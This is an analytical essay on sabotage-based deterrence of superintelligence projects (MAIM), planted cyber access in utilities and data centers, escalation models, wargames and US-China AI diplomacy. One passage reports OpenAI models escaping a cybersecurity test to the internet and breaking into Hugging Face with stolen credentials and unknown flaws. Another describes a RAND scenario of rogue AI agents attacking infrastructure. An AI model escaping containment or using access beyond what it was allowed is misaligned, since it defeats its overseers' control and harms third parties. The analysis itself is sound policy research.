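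Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Sabotage that escalates step by step would show how alarmed the other states were. The racing government would have to spend money on protection and might choose less risky research methods. If it pressed on, everyone would know its intentions. But they don't believe a state would keep racing under this pressure.

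Their answer makes MAIM more plausible by claiming less for it. The 2025 paper said states should assume that rivals would disable their projects. The reply describes something more like bargaining through sabotage, in which each attack adds to the losses a state faces if it continues. Planted access could contribute to that, because bargaining doesn't require a 91 percent chance of success. But to raise *C* far enough to stop a determined government, the saboteur would have to escalate to the upper rungs of the ladder. Abecassis notes that this replaces deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment, which he considers more dangerous.

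### Whether anyone would go through with it

Wildeford and Delaney argue that nuclear deterrence works because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, everyone can see where it came from, and the victim can almost certainly hit back. They find that MAIM has none of these advantages to the same degree. Attacks on data centers might fail, and companies could rebuild or move their training elsewhere. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the comparison is unfair because MAIM relies on stopping a project in advance rather than on retaliation, so it doesn't need attribution. Their response addresses attribution but not reliability, which matters even more for a state that intends to act first.

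Wildeford and Delaney also question the motive. China might steal the American model or catch up within months, and its nuclear weapons might still protect it from whatever the model helped to invent. Its leaders would have to be very confident that they were about to lose everything before they risked a war. But *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) argues that foreign governments could become extremely worried about American AI even while its real strategic effects remained uncertain.

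Delaney later estimated the probabilities in this argument. He gives about a 70 percent chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. If China does expect this, he puts the chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months at 60 percent. If it does attack, he gives a 60 percent chance that Washington will back down. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 percent chance of the whole sequence. These are one researcher's guesses, and shifting each by ten points could move the result as low as 15 percent or as high as 39 percent. His list of possible attacks also runs from hacking to missiles and nuclear detonations, so the chance that hidden access alone would make Washington back down must be a good deal lower.

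Work published in 2026 has mostly moved away from MAIM. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* repeats the earlier RAND criticisms and adds that superintelligence will probably arrive through many small and uneven steps, so no single moment would be worth a war. It suggests that the two countries instead make their societies harder to disrupt and promise not to attack each other's AI. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise calls for the United States to deter conflict by making its AI industry more resilient. The MAIM proposal advises against some of this hardening because it requires both sides to stay vulnerable.

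In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's AI program. They find it hard to imagine either superpower going to war over research that looks harmless, but think a government might accept even a risk of nuclear war if the other side's AI were evidently undergoing an intelligence explosion. This seems right, and it suggests that MAIM's threats would be least believable early on, when backing down would be easiest.

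Planted access would probably not deter a government determined to build superintelligence if it believed it could control the result. It might be enough to deter a government that expected only modest gains from winning the race, feared losing control, and expected its rival to stop as well.

### What Washington and Beijing say they want

American officials often talk as if they were already in the race that MAIM is supposed to prevent. In the November 2025 order launching the Genesis Mission, a federal program to apply AI to science, President Trump wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" (Ballotpedia, *Executive Order*). Rendall and colleagues quote his more recent slogan that whoever wins AI wins.

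On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an executive order entitled "Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence". The order mainly changes a name. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, reports that federal agencies must now use "super intelligence" for whatever US law already defines as artificial intelligence. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition for Congress. The order is therefore poor evidence that Washington has decided to build superintelligence in the usual sense, which is what MAIM is meant to keep states from racing to do.

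The new name could still make deterrence harder. If Beijing warned Washington not to build superintelligence, American officials following their own rules might read this as a demand to give up AI altogether. A red line would have to describe a specific activity, such as AI systems doing research without human involvement. Hendrycks and Khoja already recommend defining red lines this way.

Chinese officials say much less about winning. In June 2026 Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should not be "dominated by contest and rivalry", according to Xinhua's *AI not owned by major countries* (2026), though a government that was racing might say the same. Outside observers offer somewhat better evidence. Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. According to Mazarr, most reports on Chinese official thinking describe a gradual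 competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. Delaney says that influential people in China are more often skeptical that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. If these accounts are right, Beijing currently has little reason to sabotage American AI projects for MAIM's purposes. That could change quickly if Chinese leaders came to believe that an American recursion had begun.

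During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the subject "super intelligence", whereas the Chinese list calls it AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that nobody had explained which incidents would justify using the channel. This was still unclear on November 17, with the next talks due that month, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

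None of these statements includes a threat to sabotage an AI project or names a step that a project must not take. That is weak evidence about secret preparations, which neither government would announce, but stronger evidence against deterrence, which depends on the other side hearing the threat. Hendrycks and colleagues may be right that AI projects are already vulnerable, but there is no public sign of the shared understanding that would turn this vulnerability into MAIM.

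### The AI project and the hostage

Discussions of MAIM often merge two aims. A state might threaten data centers to make its rival stop an AI project. Or it might threaten them because they are valuable and it wants something else, such as American neutrality in a war over Taiwan. A threat can target data centers or something else, and it can demand an end to the AI project or something else, so there are four possible combinations.

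| What the state threatens | It wants the rival to stop an AI project | It wants something else, such as neutrality over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|
| AI data centers and their power | Most of MAIM's ladder | Data centers as hostages |
| Ports, water, power for cities | MAIM's top rung, and the threats Abecassis considers for winning inspections | The coercive purpose that some US officials see in Volt Typhoon |

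To stop an AI project, a state needs access to that project. The attack must have a high chance of success, because it has to keep the rival from reaching its goal, and the state must know what is happening inside the data center. Hostage-taking is less demanding because the state can threaten any valuable site and can easily see whether the rival commits the forbidden act, such as sending a fleet.

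The probability needed for deterrence is also different. Suppose defending Taiwan is worth *V* to Washington and the threatened attack would do harm *H*, whether or not the defense succeeded. Washington is then deterred if it puts the chance of the attack succeeding above *V*/*H*. If *H* is four times *V*, any chance above 25 percent is enough. Hidden access might justify an estimate that high, but it could never justify one of 91 percent.

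However, if *H* is smaller than *V*, even the certainty of an attack would not deter. A blackout that set one company's training run back by 18 hours would be trivial compared with a war over Taiwan. Data centers would make better hostages if the attacker could ruin them for months, or if hospitals, banks and the armed forces had come to depend on them without a backup. For now, a city's water and electricity are probably worth more than data centers to the people who would have to decide.

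Volt Typhoon looks much more like hostage-taking than like MAIM. Some of its intrusions predate today's AI data centers, and its known victims include utilities, telecommunications companies, and organizations on Guam and in Hawaii. The possible warning in Geneva concerned Taiwan, and no investigator cited here has reported that China tied this access to a demand about American AI. Wartime sabotage is still the more likely use, in which case the access might not be meant to coerce anyone.

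The aims could converge during a war over Taiwan. Delaney observes that attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish if fighting had already broken out there. China might then cut the power to a data center to hurt the American economy, to slow the military's use of AI, or to stop a project it feared. The outage would look the same from inside the data center in each case, and American officials would have to guess which demand, if any, they could meet to get the power back.

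## Whether planted access makes a crisis more dangerous

Suppose China has quarantined Taiwan, American ships are sailing west, and Washington tells utilities and data centers to search their networks for Chinese footholds. The order makes sense, but Chinese commanders who see their footholds disappearing might use the rest while they still can. And if the search turns up an intruder in a data center's cooling controls, American officials will have to guess whether it has been sitting there for years or is about to shut the site down. They might guess wrong and retaliate for an attack nobody ordered. Experiments support the worry about the commanders more than the worry about the officials, although none closely resembles this situation.

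### When to use access that may not last

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models when a state should use its access to a rival's computers if using it may mean losing it. The stakes, *s*, are what an attack would be worth to the state at the moment. The state knows today's stakes, but for future periods it knows only how likely each level is. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that unused access will still work in the next period, for example a year later. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that access used now will still work in the next period. A discount factor, *w*, makes future gains count for less than present ones.

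The state chooses a threshold *T* and attacks whenever the stakes reach it. Let *G*(*T*) be the average gain from those attacks and *V* the value of holding the access. Then

*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)[*G*(*T*) + *wSV*] + [1 − Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)]*wPV*

If the stakes are high enough, the state collects its gain and keeps the access with probability *S*. Otherwise it waits and keeps the access with probability *P*. Solving for *V* gives

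*V* = Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*G*(*T*) / [1 − *wP* + Pr(*s* ≥ *T*)*w*(*P* − *S*)]

The best threshold is the one that makes *V* largest. Equivalently, the state should attack when today's stakes are higher than the future value it would lose by attacking. That loss is *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*, because an attack lowers the chance of having the access next time from *P* to *S*.

Suppose the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6, *w* is 0.9 and *S* is 0.5. The access is then worth the following:

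| Attack when the stakes are at least | Value if *P* = 0.9 | Value if *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.36 | **6.36** |
| 2 | 6.80 | 6.06 |
| 3 | **6.98** | 5.45 |
| 4 | 6.76 | 4.55 |
| 5 | 5.91 | 3.33 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 1.82 |

With persistence at 0.9, the state loses about 2.5 in future value by attacking, so it should attack at stakes of 3 or more. With persistence at 0.5, unused access is no more likely to survive than used access, so the state gains nothing by waiting and should attack at any stakes. A defender whose search cut persistence from 0.9 to 0.5 could therefore cause an attack that the intruder would otherwise have put off.

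This example probably exaggerates the effect, because a search that threatens unused access would also threaten access that the state has just used. When Axelrod and Iliev instead set stealth at half of persistence, the same fall in persistence lowers the best threshold only from 3 to 2. Sabotage also tends to have low stealth, since a blackout prompts a search for its cause, and the stakes in world politics are more uneven than the rolls of a die. If the possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, and *S* is 0.1, the threshold falls from 16 to 8. On those numbers, a search provokes the state to use its access only when the stakes are already high.

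In these examples, a government also always gains from using its access. But blacking out an American city in peacetime would invite retaliation, and a government that expected to end up worse off would rather lose its access than use it.

Two of the paper's case studies compare its model with what states have done. Stuxnet relied on four zero-day flaws, any of which somebody might have found and fixed, but its designers had hidden it well. Under the model, such a weapon is best used early, and its owners did use it early. In 2010, China cut off exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in electronics, during a dispute with Japan over a detained fishing captain. Japan released him within three days, but importing countries then invested in other suppliers, and China could not use the same threat again. Axelrod and Iliev think China should have waited for something more important. So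 governments may use leverage too early even when they are not about to lose it.

One criticism of the model, made in a University of Kent blog post, is that it requires users to guess some probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. This is fair, since a Chinese officer is unlikely to know that a foothold has a persistence of 0.9. The model is less useful for predicting when an attack will happen than for showing which changes would make one more tempting.

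### A search during a crisis

Axelrod and Iliev assume that today's stakes don't help predict tomorrow's, and they acknowledge that this is a poor assumption over very short periods. In a crisis, this week's stakes are a good guide to next week's, which gives the intruder a reason to hold on to the access.

Suppose China has planted access that it can use only once to disrupt West Coast ports. It would gain 10 from attacking today, but 100 from the same attack if war broke out next week, and it puts the chance of war at 30 percent. If the access has a 90 percent chance of lasting the week, waiting is worth 27, so China waits. If an American search reduces that chance to 20 percent, waiting is worth only 6, so China attacks today.

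The 10 has to be a net value, after subtracting the harm from retaliation and from a greater risk of war. If the net value is negative, China will not attack today, however thorough the search is. The search is dangerous only if Chinese leaders already see some advantage in early disruption, as they might if they wanted to delay American ships by a few days.

The decision also depends on what Chinese operators believe about the search, and they could be wrong. If a dozen stolen passwords stopped working on the same afternoon, the operators might mistake a routine password change for a national sweep. They might also underestimate a real search and lose the access without feeling pressure to use it.

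Gartzke and Lindsay describe how this pressure could spread beyond hacking. A state with a short-lived cyber advantage has a reason to move its ships, aircraft or missiles before the advantage disappears. For example, a commander who expected to lose access to a port's cranes by Friday might want the invasion fleet to sail on Thursday, which would be much more serious than disrupting the port.

### Faster break-ins and faster repairs

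In 2014, Axelrod and Iliev expected a growing market for software flaws to lower the persistence of a flaw an attacker was saving, because someone else would be more likely to find it. The risk was small at the time. They cite research on Chrome and Firefox in which independent searchers rediscovered only about 3 to 5 percent of the flaws over three years.

In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security executives warn that AI is finding flaws faster than anyone can fix them. A secret flaw is therefore much less likely to stay secret, but the attacker loses access only when the owner fixes it. A large AI company might do that within days, while a small water utility might take months. AI has probably shortened attackers' access to data centers more than their access to the utilities that serve them. Faster repairs would do little about Volt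 Typhoon's stolen passwords, though automated monitoring of logins might catch the people using them.

AI also makes it easier to regain access. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI models found a route to the internet during a cybersecurity test. They combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Volt Typhoon's operators have used the same combination. China may be close behind in building such models. Representative Michael McCaul put the gap at three to five months (Defense One, 2026).

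But the tests behind such claims are often easier than a real intrusion. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) recommend adding defenders to these tests who can detect and respond to an attack. An intruder trying to get back in during a national search would face many such defenders.

Easy re-entry does the most to calm a crisis when an intruder can regain access after a search but not after its own attack. The intruder then has less reason to rush, because it can replace whatever a search removes. In the ports example, suppose China has an 80 percent chance of regaining lost access before the war starts. If an attack would put defenders on guard and cut that chance to 20 percent, China should wait, even during a search. If the chance would stay at 80 percent after an attack, China should attack today whether or not there is a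 search, because it would give up little by doing so.

Attackers who regain access to a control system also need to know what each command will do. Just Security describes how AI agents planted in a network could study files in place and send out only the most valuable findings. The same method might help an intruder learn a substation's controls without much suspicious traffic. But Sulmeyer expects AI to help attackers more by easing their shortage of experts than by predicting an attack's effects. A commander might therefore regain access quickly but still doubt that the attack would work.

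The pressure to use access before losing it is probably greatest in a well-defended AI data center, where defenders would search quickly and getting back in would be difficult. It is probably weakest in a small utility's office network. A mistaken attack on the data center could also cause the most alarm in a government that sees AI as central to its security.

### A rival close to superintelligence

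A state might feel that time was running out even if nobody was looking for its footholds. If Chinese leaders became convinced that an American company was a year from superintelligence, and that China could do nothing to protect itself afterward, a gain from sabotage in later years would be worth little to them. In the timing model, this means a lower *w*. If *w* falls from 0.9 to 0.5 in the table's example, with persistence still at 0.9, the best threshold drops from 3 to 1. The leaders might also expect a superintelligent AI to find all their footholds, which would lower *P* as well.

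Some of the formal work on AI races reaches a similar conclusion. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a game that the United States and China play once. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other chooses. This conclusion depends on the payoffs the analyst assigned, and in a single round a country cannot earn a reputation or suffer for breaking a promise. Later versions add repeated play, sudden breakthroughs in weapons and the possibility of a preemptive strike.

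Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can match people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that if governments believe AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else, they have a reason to go to war to stop a rival from getting it first. Such a war would be especially likely if the leading country couldn't credibly promise to restrain itself. Jim Mitre of RAND gave a more specific reason for haste when he told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI might suddenly produce a decisive "wonder weapon", such as a system with an extraordinary ability to find and exploit flaws in enemy networks.

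A RAND exercise also offers some evidence that people hurry when they believe an opportunity is about to pass. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the exercise, in which players advised the US government on how to respond to the development of AGI. Those who thought AGI would give a large advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. However, the players were only giving advice in an exercise, and they were advising Washington, so this is only indirect evidence about what Beijing would do.

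Chinese leaders do not yet appear to expect superintelligence soon, and most of the footholds investigators have found could not delay an AI project for long. Desperate leaders would look for access that could destroy equipment, or turn to missiles.

### Mistaking the purpose of a foothold

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued that uncertainty over whether a weapon is for offense or defense could lead even states content with the status quo into war. In his 2016 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, Ben Buchanan applies this reasoning to hacking. A government may break into a rival's networks only to learn what attacks the rival is planning. But if the rival finds the intruder, it knows that someone who can steal files could later shut down the system. It has good reason to assume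 the worst, because it might not be sure of the intruder's purpose until it is too late to stop an attack.

James Acton's work on inadvertent escalation describes how a more specific mistake could turn a conventional war nuclear. One side may attack a radar, satellite or communications system to weaken the other's conventional forces. If that system also supports nuclear forces, the victim may think a nuclear attack is coming and consider using nuclear weapons, even though neither side had planned to. Acton calls this sharing of equipment "entanglement". He argues that China and Russia would have strong incentives to attack such systems in the United States, and that the United States would have strong incentives to attack theirs.

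Data centers may be worsening the entanglement of nuclear and conventional systems. Schneider (2026) explains in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* that modern militaries collect warning information from so many sensors that losing one matters less than it used to. But that information goes to a few large processing centers, which often serve both nuclear and conventional users, and the move to cloud computing concentrates it further.

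In a hypothetical case, staff at a commercial data center find an intruder in the cooling controls on the fifth day of the quarantine. The site runs a bank's payment system, a hospital's records, and software that schedules military cargo for the Pacific. The intruder may be a spy who got no further than the cooling controls. It may also have planted the access years ago to threaten the bank, or last week to delay the cargo. If the site also processes missile warnings, officials have to consider whether the intruder plans to cut off those warnings before a strike. The intruder may not know which customers the site serves, so officials cannot safely infer its purpose from the harm it could do.

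Schneider thinks the most capable states could attack the power and cooling of military processing centers, but that the effects would usually be brief because these centers have generators and manual backups. An attacker would therefore gain most by timing the outage just before a larger operation. Her analysis is reasonable, and an official who accepts it may conclude from the discovery of access in the cooling controls that a larger operation is near, which could make the discovery more frightening. Schneider is more worried about attackers who quietly alter information, because operators who find one false reading may stop trusting the rest.

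How much the discovery of a foothold should alarm officials depends on how common such footholds are when no attack is coming. Suppose officials think there is a 10 percent chance that China will attack within days, and that if it is about to attack, they have a 90 percent chance of finding a foothold at this site. If they believe China plants access so widely that they would have a 60 percent chance of finding one even with no attack coming, the discovery raises their estimate of an attack only to about 14 percent. If they believe that chance is 5 percent, the discovery raises their estimate to about 67 percent.

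Years of publicity about Volt Typhoon may therefore have made this mistake less likely. An American official who knows that China has kept access to utilities since about 2019 has less reason to treat another foothold as a sign of war. New activity, such as an intruder testing commands it had left alone for years, would be much better evidence. However, officials may have trouble telling new activity from old because Volt Typhoon deletes selected log entries. A search that begins during a crisis will also find many old footholds within a few days, and officials can mistake these for a sudden run of new break-ins.

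The response to a discovery might also make the crisis more dangerous. Suppose Washington disconnects the data center, replaces passwords across several utilities and puts its forces on alert. Chinese operators would lose their access while seeing American forces prepare to fight, and they might conclude that the United States was securing its networks before attacking. The American misreading would then have created the pressure to use access that the timing model describes.

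### Wargames with a secret weapon

The best experimental evidence comes from a wargame described in *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023). It involved 580 players in 115 teams, at places including the Naval War College, Harvard, Stanford, Norway, Thailand and Argentina. Each team of four to six people acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a territorial dispute with an equally powerful neighbor. The researchers randomly gave some teams an exploit, a secret way to disable the neighbor's nuclear command system. They told others that the neighbor had the same kind of access to theirs. The rest had both the exploit and the vulnerability, or neither.

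Each team wrote a plan for a moderate crisis and then another for a full invasion. No team chose a nuclear attack in the moderate crisis, but 9 percent did after the invasion.

| | Exploit only | Exploit and vulnerability | No exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear alert, moderate crisis | 41% | 38% | 28% |
| Used the exploit after the invasion | 82% | 92% | Not supplied, though about 30% put one in their plans |
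| Nuclear attack after the invasion | 21% | 11% | 0% |

Teams that knew about a vulnerability in their own defenses were generally more cautious. If Buchanan's and Acton's fears were the main danger, these teams should have been the most aggressive. Among players whose team had only the vulnerability, 60 percent said in the moderate crisis that it made them more restrained about nuclear weapons, and 48 percent said so after the invasion. Some doubted that their weapons would work and therefore wanted to avoid a nuclear war. No team's plan listed fear of the vulnerability as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

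Having the exploit was more dangerous. Both groups of players received nearly identical warnings about uncertainty, but they tended to trust their own exploit and play down the one aimed at them. In their written plans for the invasion, 43 teams included destroying or disabling the neighbor's nuclear weapons. Of these, 39 intended to use an exploit, including 19 that combined it with attacks by other forces. The researchers had not given the other four an exploit. This looks a lot like the window that Gartzke and Lindsay describe.

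The timing also fits Axelrod and Iliev. In the moderate crisis, 45 percent of the teams with only the exploit used it, and many of the others were saving it for later. Use almost doubled after the invasion raised the stakes. A team's own vulnerability roughly halved use of the exploit in the moderate crisis, but this deterrent effect was gone by the time of the invasion.

The vulnerable teams showed signs of a slower danger. Several planned to let junior commanders launch nuclear weapons, or to automate the launch, so that a cyberattack couldn't prevent retaliation. One team ordered nuclear retaliation if an attack on its command system succeeded, even if nothing else was attacked. Such orders would make a false alarm far more dangerous.

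These results need some caution. If the four groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 29 teams, and the difference in nuclear alerts during the moderate crisis amounts to three or four teams per group. The difference in nuclear attacks is harder to attribute to chance. Teams with the exploit launched all of the roughly nine attacks, and the odds of that would be about 1 in 500 if the exploit had no effect. Only 15 percent of the players called themselves cyber experts and 16 percent nuclear experts. The teams also had no live opponent, so nobody could misread their moves or search for their access while they deliberated.

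The researchers deliberately made the exploit more powerful than a real one would probably be. A foothold in a utility could not disarm nuclear forces and would presumably give its owner less confidence. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that secret access can make its owner bolder in a severe crisis, but weaker evidence of how much bolder China would become from being able to switch off some ports. It barely tests what would happen if a search for the access began.

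### Exercises with an AI opponent

On July 21, 2026, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran a game much closer to the Taiwan case. Members of two House committees played as the United States against Red Kraken, an AI agent that CSIS had trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. CSIS set the game in the summer of 2027, with China quarantining Taiwan and preparing cyberattacks on the networks that American forces would need in order to deploy.

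Each side distributed a limited number of tokens among 10 targets, such as ports, freight railways and the AI software that plans shipments. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The Americans spread their defenses widely. Red Kraken concentrated on West Coast ports and closed or slowed them for about three to five days. When the Americans strengthened the main transport sites, Red Kraken kept attacking the ports but also attacked the software and service companies that connect shippers with terminals. In the last round, it tried to corrupt the data that logistics software uses to schedule cargo.

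The game shows why a government might want to use such access early. A three-day delay can matter while forces are moving, but not much after they have arrived. CSIS also points out that leaders would have to spend some of that time working out whether Beijing was sending a signal, preparing for war or already starting one. This resembles Buchanan's problem, except that the attack would really have begun.

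The Red Kraken game offers some evidence about which targets an attacker might choose, but little about whether choosing them would lead to war. CSIS reports a single session, the scoring rule decided what counted as a successful attack, and the American players allocated defenses rather than choosing whether to retaliate. The organizers recommend that future games vary the warning time and the risk of escalation.

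In another RAND exercise, described in *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), players responded to a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that had escaped human control. Their priorities included tools for rapidly analyzing AI and cyberattacks, and a detailed plan prepared before the crisis. The scenario suggests another possible mistake, blaming a state for an attack by rogue AI. If such agents shut down a power company during a confrontation over Taiwan, officials who already knew about Chinese footholds at the company would have an obvious but wrong suspect.

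### The record of restraint

Large collections of cases, research on hacking during conventional wars, wargames and survey experiments all suggest that cyber operations are not associated with more violent crises and sometimes help to settle them. According to Schneider, most writing on cyber operations and nuclear weapons concludes that hacking makes nuclear use more likely, but that conclusion rests mainly on theory.

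Researchers disagree about the reason for this restraint. Jon Lindsay emphasizes that Stuxnet's physical effects were temporary, and Erik Gartzke argues that such limited effects give hacking only a minor role in nuclear politics. Sarah Kreps and Schneider suggest that a cyberattack may not provoke the emotions that more visible uses of force do. If they are right, an attack through planted access that killed people, for example by cutting power to a hospital during a heat wave, could weaken this restraint. Their evidence also comes from surveys of how people react to a described attack, whereas officials in a crisis would have to act on their reactions.

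Hacking can give leaders an alternative to violence. Erica and Shawn Lonergan argue that a cyber operation lets a government respond to a provocation while signaling that it does not want a wider fight. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump called off air strikes, and the United States reportedly hacked Iranian military computers instead. Such a response is easier if the access already exists, so planted access might sometimes prevent a missile strike. Players in the 2023 wargame often chose their exploit for similar reasons, describing it as less escalatory, but their choice was hardly reassuring because they were disabling a rival's nuclear command system.

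In several known cases, a government discovered planted sabotage access in peacetime. Washington responded to Volt Typhoon with public warnings and court-ordered seizures, which is good evidence that a discovery outside a crisis need not lead to violence. Known cases of such access being used against the control systems of a major power are much rarer. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine happened during a war Russia was already fighting against a weaker country. Iran-backed hackers attacked American water utilities in July 2026, but Iran had been striking data centers in the Gulf with drones since March, so those attacks cannot show whether sabotage would turn a tense peace into a war.

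The most worrying access may also be missing from the record because those who hold it are waiting to use it. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders against judging their vulnerability by what attackers do when the stakes are low or moderate. AI could also make past cases a poorer guide. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) argue that AI-enabled cyberattacks now rival physical weapons. If they are right, that would undermine Lindsay's and Gartzke's explanations for the restraint so far.

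No publicly known case involves two nuclear powers that found each other's planted access while their forces were preparing to fight. Many such crises would have to pass without escalation before the record was reassuring. If each one carried a 26 percent risk of escalation, there would still be about a 1 in 20 chance that ten in a row would pass without any.

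## Whether one side's planted access leads the other to plant its own

The United States appears to have started planting access abroad before China gained footholds in American utilities, so those footholds do not appear to have prompted the American effort. American operators had apparently put implants in Iranian networks by the early 2010s, while the earliest Volt Typhoon intrusions that investigators have dated began around 2019. China could still have imitated the United States, or each side's actions could have led the other to plant more access than it otherwise would have.

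### The American record

Early in the Obama administration, the United States drew up a plan called Nitro Zeus for a cyberattack on Iran in case nuclear diplomacy failed and fighting broke out. The attack would have disabled Iran's air defenses, communications and crucial parts of its power grid, according to Sanger and Mazzetti's *U.S. Had Cyberattack Plan If Iran Nuclear Dispute Led to Conflict*. At its height, the planning involved thousands of people and tens of millions of dollars, and it included placing implants in Iranian networks to "prepare the battlefield". Their longer account (2016) adds that the plan gave President Obama an option short of full-scale war, and that the government shelved it after the nuclear deal. Shelving the plan would not by itself have removed the implants.

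Nitro Zeus fitted a general policy set out in Presidential Policy Directive 20, which Obama secretly signed in 2012 and Edward Snowden leaked the next year. The directive required agencies to identify targets where a cyberattack would compare well with other instruments of national power, and to "establish and maintain" the ability to attack them. Buchanan and Cunningham contrast this with the White House's public fact sheet, which emphasized restraint and didn't mention offensive capabilities. But the directive also required the president's approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, even one meant only to collect intelligence.

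The Trump administration loosened these controls in 2018. Vincent Stewart, a former deputy head of the US military's hacking force, Cyber Command, said that changes in the law also allowed more preparation inside foreign networks. Cyber Command had previously faced limits on such work outside counterterrorism, he said, but could now do it "against all of our peers and competitors".

In June 2019 the New York Times reported that the United States had put computer code inside Russia's power grid. The article, Sanger and Perlroth's *U.S. Escalates Online Attacks on Russia’s Power Grid*, drew on three months of interviews with current and former officials and described the operation as a warning to Vladimir Putin. According to Bloomberg News' *U.S. Ramps Up Online Attacks on Russian Power Grid, NYT Says*, American hackers had been probing the grid since at least 2012, but there was no evidence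 that they had turned off any power.

The public evidence about American access to Chinese networks is mostly about intentions. *Volt Typhoon and the Disruption of the U.S. Cyber Strategy* (Rosenzweig, 2024) describes a common belief among American strategists that China would not turn off New York's lights because the United States would turn off Beijing's. Rosenzweig, a former Homeland Security official, writes that the U.S. government therefore took steps to be able to threaten Chinese infrastructure. He doesn't identify any Chinese network that American operators have entered.

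OODA Loop's *Pentagon moves to build AI tools for China cyber operations* summarizes a February 2026 Financial Times report that the Pentagon was talking to leading AI companies about automated reconnaissance of China's power grids and utilities. The Pentagon wanted to use the results in its war plans but had not decided which companies would take part, according to The Asia Business Daily's *U.S. Department of Defense Begins Developing AI Weapons to Penetrate Chinese Networks*. Such reconnaissance would help the Pentagon plant access, but the talks are not evidence that it has done so.

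### The power cut in Caracas

On January 3, 2026, parts of Caracas lost power while American forces were capturing Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump credited "a certain expertise", and much of the press reported a cyberattack. One argument for a cyberattack was that the lights went off instantly and several substations had power again within two hours. Gary Barlet, a former Air Force cyber officer, said in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) that bombed substations would not have recovered so quickly.

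But somebody had attacked at least three substations with physical weapons. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) describes videos and photographs of apparent bullet holes, oil leaks and destroyed equipment. Experts who studied them thought the damage alone could explain the outages. Others had taken the blackout's length, roughly two hours, as evidence of a cyberattack, but these experts considered it consistent with a physical attack, since a pure cyberattack might have lasted only minutes. Airwars (2026), which tracks harm to civilians in war, quotes the Venezuelan utility as saying that the attack put four power lines out of service.

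Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had confirmed a cyberattack on the grid when CyberScoop published its article. The evidence shows at most that hacking may have assisted a physical attack, perhaps by mapping the grid beforehand or briefly blinding the defenders. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets had probably taken months. If he is right, American operators were in Venezuelan systems well before the raid.

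RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity* argues that the uncertainty over what hacking contributed in Caracas itself has strategic consequences. Other governments, for example, could prepare for an American ability to black out cities by computer, whether or not the United States used it there.

### China's accusations

In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of attacking the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which keeps the country's standard time. Power companies, banks, telephone networks and the armed forces rely on its signals. The ministry alleged that the NSA had stolen information from employees' phones in 2022, used 42 "special cyberattack weapons" on the center's internal networks, and tried to enter a key timing system in 2023 and 2024. The ministry said it had evidence but included none in its online announcement, according to Fortune (2025).

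Cui (2025), in *Ministry exposes US plot to tamper with Beijing Time*, lists power outages, transport paralysis and failed space launches among the possible results of such an attack. These are the ministry's estimates, and they don't show what the intruders intended. But American agencies inferred Volt Typhoon's purpose partly from its interest in networks that hold few secrets. The system that distributes Beijing Time also holds few secrets, so if the NSA did try to enter it, the same reasoning would suggest preparation for sabotage.

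By August 2026 the Chinese Foreign Ministry was describing the NSA in almost the same language the US government uses for Volt Typhoon. Feng quotes ministry spokesperson Lin Jian accusing the United States of "pre-positioning cyberattack capabilities" for large-scale destruction. The Chinese security company 360 told Feng's newspaper that North American groups had attacked energy, telecommunications and transport operators in 2025, but it didn't give the newspaper any victims' names or technical details that outsiders could check.

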